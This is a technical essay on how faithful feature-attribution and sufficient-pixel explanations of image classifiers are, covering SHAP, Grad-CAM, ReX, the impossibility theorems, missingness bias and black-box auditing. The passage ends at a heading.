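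Even simple masking is harder for an auditor who can reach the classifier only through an interface. ReX masks pixels by setting their rescaled colours to a baseline value of zero, but an interface accepts only ordinary colours and rescales them itself. The auditor has to work out which ordinary colour will become zero. For the usual rescaling of photographs, it is a grey with red, green and blue values of about 124, 116 and 104. A different rescaling would need a different colour, and the owner may not say which rescaling the classifier uses.

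The auditor also has to trust that the classifier processes masked images the same way as ordinary ones. A dishonest owner could detect the altered inputs and run a harmless model on them instead. Rawal and colleagues reproduced this attack with lending and criminal justice models that relied on gender or race when given real people's data. In ten experiments, SHAP and LIME ranked the sensitive feature first in no more than 5% of cases, with one exception. These experiments used tabular data, but a half-grey photograph is probably at least as easy to detect as an altered row of a table.

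### Auditors who cannot send new inputs

Some auditors have only records of past inputs and outputs. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 of the European Union's AI Act as giving regulators access to test data and outputs, but not always letting them run the model on new inputs. This reading needs checking against the law, both because they cite paragraph 12 for it in one place and paragraph 13 in another, and because it favours the method they propose. If this reading is right, a regulator with access only to test data and outputs could not use any of the seven methods in the table.

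A common way around the problem is to train a second model to imitate the first and explain the imitation. Rawal and colleagues tested this by repeating an audit in which The Markup, a news organisation, examined Amazon's product rankings. They trained several imitations on listings collected from the site. Two of them predicted the rankings with the same 69% accuracy, but SHAP gave a different explanation for each of which features mattered. Amazon could dismiss either explanation as describing the imitation and not its own system. The same objection would apply to a Grad-CAM map from a network trained to imitate a hospital's classifier.

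Rawal and colleagues propose scoring each feature by how much knowing it helps to predict the recorded outputs, instead of imitating the model. Their method, Rule of Thumb, needs no further runs of the original model. It also withstood the attack with altered inputs, ranking the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment.

Records of a model's inputs and outputs can show which inputs predict its output, but not which ones it uses. A program that returns the first of two inputs that always match would produce the same records if it returned the second, so no method could tell from them which input it uses. To find out whether a network uses the metal token on an X-ray, someone has to cover the token and run the network again.

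### Does more access make an explanation more faithful?

A method that uses only a network's outputs can be as faithful as one that also uses its internal layers. Faithfulness concerns what the output depends on, and a black-box method can test that directly by changing the input. Details of the internal layers that make no difference to the output can still affect a white-box explanation.

Sundararajan and colleagues propose that an attribution method should give two networks the same scores if the networks give the same output for every input. They call this requirement implementation invariance. Integrated gradients meets it because the gradient with respect to the input depends only on how outputs change with inputs. DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on, does not meet it.

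Grad-CAM can fail this requirement too, as the earlier example with a four-cell feature map shows. The map was 1 at the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and Grad-CAM highlighted both corners. If $a$ and $d$ are the values in these corners, the score is $3a - d$. Now build a second network that subtracts 1 from every cell of the feature map and adds 2 to the score at the end:

$$3(a-1) - (d-1) + 2 = 3a - d$$

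The two networks give the same score to every image, but in the second the feature map is 0 in the two corners and −1 elsewhere. Its Grad-CAM weight is still 0.5, so no cell has a positive value and the heat map is blank. At least one of the two heat maps must misrepresent what the score depends on, and the error comes from information that black-box methods do not use.

Experiments don't show a general advantage for white-box methods either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* masked pixels in order of their scores and measured the classifier's average confidence as it did so (lower is better). The average was about 0.1 for RISE, 0.211 for a white-box method that traces attention through a vision transformer, and between 0.432 and 0.525 for Grad-CAM on three other networks. The test favoured RISE because it masked pixels by setting them to zero, which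 is also how RISE makes its maps. When the test used a blur instead, the order of the networks reversed. The results are good evidence that black-box methods can compete with white-box ones, though they only weakly suggest that black-box methods are better.

White-box access is more useful when the auditor distrusts the model's owner. An auditor with the complete model can run it without relying on answers from the owner's server, and can search it for a part that detects masked images.

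## Can importance scores tell a user what the model would do on a changed input?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users cannot safely predict a model's response to a changed input from SHAP or integrated gradients scores unless they know something else about the model. People often make such predictions. For example, they take a high score for the metal token on an X-ray as a sign that covering the token would change the diagnosis, and a score of zero as a sign that it would not. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result.

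### What the theorem says

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline, as they do for integrated gradients.

Linearity applies to models whose features do not interact, so the output is a sum $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. For such a model, a linear method gives feature $j$ the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For SHAP, the proof covers only the marginal value function, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional one.

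The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature varies within a small range around its current value and the others stay fixed. For example, they may want to know whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. They see only the scores and apply some rule to them, such as "a positive score means raising the feature raises the output".

To measure how good a rule is, take all the models whose output rises in a particular way near the input, and all those whose output falls in a particular way. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right about any of the rising models, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right about any of the falling ones. The theorem states that for every rule,

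$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1, with 0.5 for each. The same limit holds for any other pair of behaviours, including "the output changes" and "the output stays the same".

This is a worst-case result. It shows that a user cannot rule out, from the scores alone, a model on which the rule fails. It does not imply that SHAP misleads people half the time on the networks they train. The theorem also requires that some of the baseline lie outside the small range, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

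### One score, three behaviours

An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the feature is a brightness $z$ between 0 and 1, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 0.5. Completeness requires its score to be the model's output at 0.5 minus its output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
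| $\min(1.5z,\ 1-z)$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| $\min(1.25z,\ 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Increasing the brightness slightly raises one model's output, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged, yet all three get a score of 0.5. The score depends on the outputs at brightness 0 and 0.5, but the user wants to know the outputs at brightnesses between 0.4 and 0.6.

Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. If we change the model $z$ so that its output falls from 0.5 at brightness 0 to 0.4 at brightness 0.4, and leave it unchanged at higher brightnesses, its score becomes zero.

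Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any desired score, they change the function outside the range until it gets that score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a one-feature function keeps its score when it becomes one term of a sum.

The plain gradient is correct for all three models in the table, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer such questions correctly if the change is small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the change is.

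The failures do not require specially built models. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. For certain baselines, the sign of the score at $x = 1$ disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time. (The proof needs a baseline that averages zero, which the statement of the result omits.)

They then tested ten trained networks for each of eight datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on three collections of small images every method was close to guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because each feature was a single pixel, while the SHAP software estimated its scores by masking groups of pixels. Few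 users would also ask what happens when one pixel becomes slightly brighter.

### Running the model instead

Anyone who can run the model can test the changed inputs directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output cannot change faster than some known rate $L$. Their test tries random values of the feature within a range $\delta$ and reports an effect if the output moves. It never gives a false alarm, and by their formula, the chance that $n$ runs detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is

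$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so a ten-pixel watermark needs about 20,000 runs for a chance of just over 90%.

The test needs so many runs because it covers every possible change to the ten pixels. A user who wants to know the effect of one change, such as covering the metal token in grey, only needs to run the model once more, on the changed image.

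The theorem doesn't rule out every use of the scores. If the model is linear, they show what changing a feature would do. In the brightness example, they also give the correct effect of moving the feature all the way to its baseline value, a fall of 0.5 for all three models in the table. When features interact, the scores no longer give this effect. In the three-patch bus classifier, patch A has a SHAP value of 2/3, but masking A alone doesn't change the output.

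The theorem also assumes that a feature can take many values, so it does not directly cover superpixels that are either visible or masked. However, the best-known counterexamples to SHAP use features with only two values.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, describe a family of classifiers with two features. One member of the family assigns these classes:

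| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), which is in class 3. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. Fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees class 3, so feature 1 is relevant. Feature 2 is irrelevant because it belongs to no abductive explanation.

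The SHAP calculation averages the class numbers over all the rows that match the known features. The average is 2.5 with nothing known, 3 with feature 1 known, 3.5 with feature 2 known, and 3 with both known.

| Order | Gain from feature 1 | Gain from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, then 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.5** |

The feature that settles whether the class is 3 gets zero, and the feature that makes no difference to this gets all the credit.

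Class numbers are only names, so an average of 3.5 is meaningless if class 3 is "bus" and class 4 is "cat". Users of SHAP on images normally explain the score of one class, which avoids this problem. If the output is 1 for class 3 and 0 for any other class, feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 1/2 and feature 2 gets 0.

This objection does not apply to an example in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also by Huang and Marques-Silva, where a classifier with four features always outputs 0 or 1. In the table, the rows give the values of features 1 and 2, and the columns give the values of features 3 and 4.

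| Features 1, 2 | 3, 4 = 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input (0, 0, 1, 1), in bold, has two abductive explanations: features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 4 together. Feature 3 is in neither, so it is irrelevant, and the other features are relevant. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the SHAP scores for features 1 to 4 are −1/8, −1/3, 1/12 and 0, so the irrelevant feature 3 has a nonzero score and the relevant feature 4 has a score of zero. The marginal and conditional value functions are equal here, so switching between them would not change the scores.

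Feature 4 gets zero because its effects cancel out. Learning its value raises the average output by 1/8 if only feature 1 is known, and lowers it by 1/8 if only feature 2 is known. Both changes double to 1/4 in size if feature 3 is also known. In every other case, learning feature 4 doesn't change the average output.

The score of feature 3 is defensible, although Huang and Marques-Silva regard such examples as a refutation of SHAP. Changing feature 2 alone turns the output to 1, while changing features 2 and 3 together leaves it at 0. The classifier therefore uses feature 3 on some changed inputs, even though no abductive explanation includes it. The zero for feature 4 is harder to defend, at least if users take it to mean "no effect", because changing feature 1 alone leaves the output at 0, but changing features 1 and 4 together turns it to 1.

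In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature received a non-zero score for at least one input. In 11.90%, a relevant feature received a score of zero for at least one input. Both errors occurred for the same input in 3.96% of functions, but in only about 0.5% of all function-input pairs. These rates are weak evidence about trained networks, which are nothing like functions picked at random. Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that functions with these faults exist for any number of features above two or three.

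### Can a different value function repair SHAP?

The critics now think that SHAP can be repaired. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue, following work by their group from 2024, that the fault lies in the value function and not in Shapley values themselves. They replace the average output with a test of whether the known features guarantee the decision:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the decision} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

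For the four-feature classifier, this value is 1 if $S$ contains feature 2 and at least one of features 1 and 4. The Shapley values are then:

| Feature | Relevant | SHAP score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −1/8 | 1/6 |
| 2 | yes | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | no | 1/12 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 1/6 |

The repair works as intended, always giving an irrelevant feature a score of zero and a relevant one a positive score. But the scores no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. A zero still does not mean that changing the feature leaves the output unchanged, because feature 3 can cancel the effect of changing feature 2.

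Computing the repaired scores is the larger difficulty, because checking a guarantee means considering every possible value of the other features. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that there is probably no fast algorithm for computing exact scores that respect relevance, even for a family of simple circuits whose SHAP scores can be computed quickly.

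Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, but the fault can then return. Suppose the sample for the four-feature classifier contains the original input, (0, 0, 1, 1), and only one input with an output of 1, (1, 1, 0, 0). These two inputs differ in every feature, so fixing any single feature seems to guarantee the decision. All four features, including the irrelevant one, then get a score of 1/4. The risk is probably greater for images, where even a large sample includes only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

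Their tool, nuSHAP, ranked features very differently from the standard SHAP software. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset with four features and 0.0 for handwritten digits. Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all of their tests. They treat nuSHAP's rankings as correct, although the two tools measure different things and nuSHAP's guarantees hold only for the sample. Some of the disagreement may also come from estimation error, since Huang and Marques-Silva found in 2023 that the standard software's rankings almost never matched those of exact SHAP scores, even on small circuits.

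As the bus classifier showed, SHAP values need not add up to the output for a masked image. No value function can fix this, because the problem comes from giving each feature a single number. B alone and C alone each give an output of 0, so each would need a score of 0, but together they give an output of 1, so their scores would have to add up to 1.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a minimum total error of this kind for certain functions in which features matter only in combination. In the paper's calculations, the error grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. Scoring groups of features can reduce the error to zero if the groups match the combinations that the function uses. The theorems concern networks designed to compute their output as such a sum, but the same arithmetic applies to post-hoc scores.

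### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) proves a theorem about changing the model while the input stays the same. When features are collinear, or strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features; the scores need not add up to anything.

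The short proof starts with two training runs that produce models ranking income and debt in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The key assumption is that such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues show that they do, and that they can be equally accurate, if the correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither.

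The theorem therefore does not apply to one fixed model. A hospital with a single network can rank features by that network's scores, and whether the ranking describes the network doesn't depend on what retraining would produce. The theorem matters for claims meant to hold after retraining, such as "income is the main factor in our lending decisions". In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%, though these ranked features by importance over a whole dataset rather than for single decisions.

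Their remedy is to average the importance scores of 25 or more separately trained models and report ties where the order is unreliable. This makes sense for describing what a training procedure tends to produce, but it could hide a fault in the model in use. If the X-ray network in use relies on the metal token and the 24 others identify the hospital from the rest of the image, the average will give the token little weight.

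The proof does not depend on the method used to calculate importance, so it also applies to rankings from Grad-CAM or ReX if retrained networks rank two regions in opposite orders.

### Do the other results reach Grad-CAM and ReX?

The theorem about complete and linear methods does not cover Grad-CAM, because the pixel values in its map do not add up to a difference between two outputs. Grad-CAM discards negative values, enlarges a small grid and uses no baseline. In a network such as ResNet, the values in the grid's cells do add up to the class score, apart from a constant, before Grad-CAM discards the negative ones. But that score is a weighted sum of the cells, and the theorem's negative conclusion does not hold for weighted sums.

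Grad-CAM has a similar problem. It uses only the feature maps and gradients for one image, so two networks with the same values for that image can behave differently on another. Suppose a feature map has a single cell $a$ with value 1, and one network's score is $a$ while the other's is $\max(a, 0.9)$. Both scores have a slope of 1 at $a = 1$, so their Grad-CAM maps are the same. But setting the cell to 0 lowers the first score by 1 and the second by 0.1.

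ReX does not produce complete and linear scores either. Its explanation is a claim that the classifier gives one masked image the same label as the original. ReX has already tested this by running the masked image through the classifier, so the claim needs no theorem. A user can infer little from it about other changes, and even revealing more pixels can make the classifier give a different label.

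A ReX explanation also does not show what would happen if the user covered the pixels it contains. For example, ReX can return A both for the three-patch bus classifier and for one that gives the label "bus" only when A is visible. Covering A in the original image removes the label in the second classifier but not in the first, which also accepts B and C. The user can find out which kind of classifier they have by covering A and running it again.

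## Are the pixels that suffice for a decision the ones the model used?

A ReX explanation shows that a small set of pixels gets the original label when everything else is masked. This does not establish that these pixels are why the classifier gave the whole image that label. Other pixels in the image might also have been enough, changing pixels outside the set might change the label, and the classifier might give the set the same label with hardly any of the original confidence.

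### Several sets that are each enough

In a photograph of a starfish, Chockler and colleagues found four separate sets of pixels that each get the label "starfish" on their own. By default, ReX returns only the set that its ranking reaches first. Covering that set might well leave the label unchanged, because the other three would still be visible.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes MultEX, a tool that searches for such sets. MultEX starts from ReX's map and shows the classifier only the pixels inside a small, randomly placed circle. If the classifier does not give the original label, MultEX enlarges the circle a few times, then moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility and tries again. Once a circle contains enough pixels to produce the label, MultEX removes those that aren't needed. It then selects sets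 that overlap no more than the user allows.

The table shows how many non-overlapping sets it found for ResNet50 on 3,923 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

| Sufficient sets found | Images, with no minimum confidence | Images, with at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 2,052 |
| 2 | 688 | 1,216 |
| 3 | 1,048 | 489 |
| 4 | 974 | 135 |
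| 5 or more | 880 | 31 |

With no minimum confidence, 92% of the images had more than one sufficient set, and with the 90% minimum, 48% did. The true numbers may be higher, because the search is partly random and leaves out overlapping sets. An image can have far too many sufficient sets to list. For example, if a classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green, any half of the pixels in an all-green image is a minimal sufficient set, so an image of only 20 pixels has 184,756 of them.

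Finding several sufficient sets of pixels can expose a fault that might not show in a single set. ResNet50 labels one photograph "tennis racket", and two of the sets that MultEX found include part of the racket. A third shows only part of the player's shorts, and the classifier is slightly more confident in it (0.25, compared with about 0.23 for the others). This does not prove that the shorts affected the decision on the whole photograph, where the racket was also visible. To test that, a user would have to cover the shorts and see whether the confidence falls.

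### When more pixels change the label

Kelly and Chockler give an example of a sufficient set of pixels that stops being sufficient when more of the image is visible. ResNet50 labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of its pixels gets the same label. Revealing 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. When the whole photograph is visible, the label is "ladybug" again.

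A classifier is monotonic if, once the visible pixels are enough to produce the label, revealing more never changes it. Kelly and Chockler prove that for a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If two such sets shared no pixels, masking only the necessary set would have to change the label. But the sufficient set would still be fully visible, so the label would have to stay the same.

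If the classifier is not monotonic, the sufficient set and the necessary set can have no pixels in common. In the earlier example, patch A is enough for "bus" unless the ladder D is visible without the route number B. A is therefore sufficient on its own. B is necessary because masking only B in the complete image leaves D visible without it, which removes the label.

### Necessary and complete explanations

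Kelly and Chockler propose complete explanations, which are sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary, with no smaller subset that is both. Checking the two conditions takes two runs of the classifier. For the three-patch bus classifier, which needs either A or both B and C, the results are:

| Set | Label when only the set is visible | Label when only the set is masked | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
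| A | bus | bus | no |
| B and C | bus | bus | no |
| A and B | bus | other | yes |
| A and C | bus | other | yes |

Neither minimal sufficient set is necessary. The complete explanations, A with B and A with C, better show what the decision on the whole image depended on, because masking either one removes the label. But the definition gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and a user who saw only A with B would not learn that C plays the same role as B.

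A complete explanation can also leave out a decisive patch. In the example with the route number, A alone is complete, since the model gives the label when only A is visible and doesn't when A is masked. But a set must also include B to keep the label no matter which other pixels are visible. Kelly and Chockler also define this stricter kind of sufficiency, but their algorithm can't guarantee it because each step tests only two images, one with the candidate set visible and one with it masked.

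Masking a complete explanation also shows how the network labels the rest of the image. The network then labels the ladybug a "leaf beetle". It labels a colobus monkey a guenon, another kind of monkey, when the area around the muzzle is masked. Kelly and Chockler take this as a sign that the network uses the muzzle to tell the species apart. This is plausible, although the new label may also depend on the blank area the mask leaves.

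### A label without its confidence

A sufficient set of pixels can keep the label but lose nearly all of the confidence. ResNet50 labels one of Kelly and Chockler's photographs "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. Given just the sufficient set, it returns the same label with a confidence of 0.04. Such a set does little to explain why the network was 60% confident in the full image's label.

Kelly and Chockler therefore also look for sets of pixels that restore the original confidence. For the washbasin, a complete explanation raised the confidence to 0.757, higher than for the whole photograph. Bringing it back down to 0.6 required 82% of the image. The model labels the pixels added in this last step "washbasin" when they are shown alone, but they lower its confidence when added to the others.

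Kelly and Chockler ranked pixels with ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM and applied the same procedure to each ranking. The table gives sizes averaged over three networks and three image collections, except where a network is named.

| Ranking | Sufficient set | Set that restores the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% of the image | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin | 59% |

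ReX's sufficient sets are less than a third the size of LIME's, but this advantage almost disappears when the set has to restore the model's confidence. The remaining differences are small compared with the variation between images, since the standard deviation of set size was about 30% of the image for each method. ReX is better at finding a few pixels that keep the label, but this is weak evidence that it is better at identifying all the pixels that contribute to the score.

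The 53% probably includes some pixels that were added only because the search has to match the original confidence to four decimal places, so it doesn't mean that the networks used about half of each image. If one more pixel takes the confidence from just below the target to just above it, the search has to continue. Repeating the search with a looser target would show how much of the 53% was added for this reason.

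### The problem with masked images

Most of the images in these experiments are largely blank, but the networks learned from complete photographs. A network's response to such an out-of-distribution image may be weak evidence of how it classified the original.

The same objection applies to SHAP when it masks superpixels with a fixed colour. A superpixel is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so with 20 superpixels, half of the comparisons behind each SHAP value start from an image with fewer than ten visible. Grad-CAM avoids the problem when it makes its map, because it runs the network only on the original image.

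In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and watched how ResNet-50's labels changed. The network relabelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. When the researchers blacked out a random half of each image, the labels shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of the mask. Its labels changed quickly even when the researchers started by removing the squares that looked least important.

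This bias can make explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight baseline colours and compared the squares that it ranked highest. The results for different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. They then masked the highest-ranked squares, and the label changed about as fast with LIME's ranking for ResNet-50 as with a random ranking or one made for a different type of network.

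Both problems were much smaller for a vision transformer, which can leave out the tokens for the missing squares instead of painting over them. Retraining ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images also helped, and LIME's ranking then did better than a random one. But an explanation of the retrained network may not be true of the original.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the same bias for SHAP, and measures it by comparing how often the network predicts each class for ordinary and masked images. This measure can overstate the bias when most of the image is masked. If every pixel is masked, all the images are identical, so even an unbiased network gives them the same label.

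The bias is a bigger problem for necessary sets than for sufficient ones. If masking some pixels changes the label, the network may have needed them, or the mask may look like something else, so pixels the network didn't need can seem necessary. If the network still gives the right label out of 1,000 when only a few pixels are visible, those pixels probably contributed to it, unless the mask itself suggests that label. For example, if the photograph shows a crossword puzzle, a pattern of masked squares might keep the label almost regardless of which pixels are visible.

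### Meaningless pixels that classifiers accept

Carter, Jain and colleagues (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, 2020) looked for small sets of pixels that a network classifies with high confidence when all the other pixels are set to the average colour. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, sets that were enough for 99% confidence covered less than 5% of the image on average. Four people who saw only 5% of the pixels named the right class 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the complete images.

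On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they lay along the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Low confidence can't explain these results, so either the networks rely on patterns people don't notice, or the patterns matter only because the rest of the image is masked.

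To decide between these explanations, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet20 network classified 92.5% of new images correctly from their selected pixels, the same as when it was trained and tested on complete images. With a random 5% of the pixels, it classified only 50% correctly. Carter and colleagues conclude that the small sets contain real statistical patterns that help predict the class.

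A weakness of this test is that the positions of the kept pixels could reveal the original network's answer. That network's scores on each complete image determined which pixels to keep, including in the test images. The new networks may therefore have learned to recognise the selection rather than a pattern that any network uses on a complete photograph.

Another of their results fits this suspicion. A ResNet18 correctly classified 95% of the images reduced to pixels chosen with its own scores, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same complete images, correctly classified only 26% of them. Carter and colleagues suggest instead that the images contain many useful patterns and that each network learns different ones. The experiments do not rule out either explanation, but they show that a strange-looking set of pixels is not necessarily a mistake by the explanation method, since the network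 does give it the label.

### Does ReX have an answer?

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* replies that classifiers still label ReX's masked images sensibly, and that ReX's pixel sets almost always fall inside or overlap the outline a person drew around the object.

A ReX set that gets the right label is weak evidence that the classifier copes with masking, because ReX searches until it finds one that does. In the tutorial's ladybird example, 763 of the 1,106 masked copies lost the label. Some must have lacked the pixels the classifier needed, but others may have lost it because of the mask.

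Chockler and colleagues measured how much of each ReX set was inside the human outlines in VOC2012, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. The average was 64% for ResNet50, 63% for ConvNeXt and 55% for a vision transformer. KernelSHAP's sets for ResNet50 covered 77% of the image, and only 16% of their pixels were inside the outlines, which suggests that the objects fill roughly a sixth of the picture. ReX therefore did much better than chance, but on average more than a third of the pixels in its sets were still outside the object. A set counts as overlapping even if only one of its pixels is inside.

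More importantly, agreement with a human outline is evidence of plausibility. It cannot show that the network used those pixels on the complete image.

Chockler and colleagues also argue that a photograph with something in front of its subject is a valid image. They made a collection of such images by placing black patches on ImageNet photographs so that the label did not change. Because the patches were chosen this way, the collection can't show that masking is harmless in general. A photograph with one patch is also much closer to an ordinary image than one with 96% of its pixels masked.

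### Fifteen classifiers compared

If ReX's sets depend on how well a network copes with masking, their size is hard to interpret. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) used ReX to compare 15 networks, three from each of five families, on 1,000 ImageNet images. It measured accuracy on the half of the images that had known labels.

| Family | Average size of the set, as a share of the image | Accuracy |
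|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5% to 8% | 88% to 89% |
| EVA | 5% to 7% | 89% |
| ViT | 10% to 16% | 87% to 90% |
| ResNet152 | 13% to 14% | 83% to 84% |
| Inception | 23% to 25% | 80% to 84% |

The paper suggests that larger networks tend to have smaller sets, perhaps because they overfit. But in Chockler and colleagues' experiments, ReX's sets for ResNet50, which has about 26 million parameters, averaged 3% of an ImageNet image. The largest EVA network has about a billion parameters, and its sets averaged 5%. The two studies used different images, but the comparison makes network size a doubtful explanation.

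The paper also suggests that networks with large sets are less able to handle masked images. If so, the 25% for Inception may partly reflect its trouble with blank areas rather than how much of a photograph it uses. Carter and colleagues' results complicate this explanation too. They trained networks with a random fifth of the pixels set to zero, which made them about 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate on corrupted images. The explanation would predict that these networks need fewer pixels for a confident decision, but they needed more. However, the researchers also dropped pixels during testing, which may have made the sets larger.

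The sets differed in location as well as size. For the best network in each family, the average overlap between two networks' sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical sets. This low overlap is weaker evidence of different reasoning than it seems, because most images have several sufficient sets and ReX returned only one for each network. Two networks that accept exactly the same sets could therefore get different explanations.

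For a photograph of a home theatre, ReX found very similar sets of sufficient pixels for a ConvNeXt and an EVA network, but the first labelled the image "television" and the second labelled it "home theater". Knowing which pixels are enough does not explain why a network chose one of these labels over the other.

When a network's label was wrong, its pixel sets were larger by an average of 2.6% of the image, after allowing for differences between networks. The paper suggests that developers could use an unusually large set as a warning of a mistake. But on CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that wrong answers had smaller sets at every confidence level they tried. The studies used different networks, images and search methods, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result, and the size of a set is not yet a dependable warning.

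### What would change with another baseline?

Changing the colour of the mask is unlikely to solve the problem. Jain and colleagues found much the same bias when they replaced black with the average colour of the dataset (close to ReX's default), a random colour for each image, or a random colour for each pixel.

Blurring the masked areas reduced the bias but did not remove it, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over. If a network can too, it will give the fully blurred image the original label, and ReX's explanation will contain no pixels.

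Leaving out tokens avoids having to choose a baseline, but it works only for transformers. It also requires changing how the network runs, so an auditor who can only send images to a classifier cannot do it.

Another option is to require a set of pixels to keep the label with several baselines. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow this, and also allow another photograph as the baseline, though their experiments used only a baseline of zero. If a set keeps the label with grey, black and blurred baselines, the label is less likely to depend on one of them. Such sets would probably be larger, and each extra baseline would require more runs of the classifier.

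Inpainting, where a second model fills the masked area with realistic content, would make the images look more like the training data, but it would also change what the test measures. If only a tyre is visible, the second model may generate the rest of the bus, and the classifier may then recognise the generated parts. The tyre would count as sufficient because the second model could predict the bus from it. Conditional SHAP has the same problem, since it gives credit to features that help to predict other features.

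Inpainting could also hide a fault. If an engineer masks the metal token on an X-ray to test whether the diagnosis depends on it, an inpainting model trained on X-rays from the same hospital would probably draw another token in the gap. The diagnosis would then stay the same even if the classifier relied on the token. A grey square would remove the token, but real X-rays don't contain grey squares. Pasting in the other hospital's token would be a better test, because it changes the suspected feature while keeping the image realistic.

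## Do the maps follow the model when its weights or its rule are changed?

Researchers can also test an explanation method by keeping the image the same and changing the network. If the method produces the same heat map for an untrained network as for a trained one, the map cannot show what the trained network learned. Researchers can also train a network to rely on a known part of the image, then check whether the map highlights that part.

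### Networks with random weights

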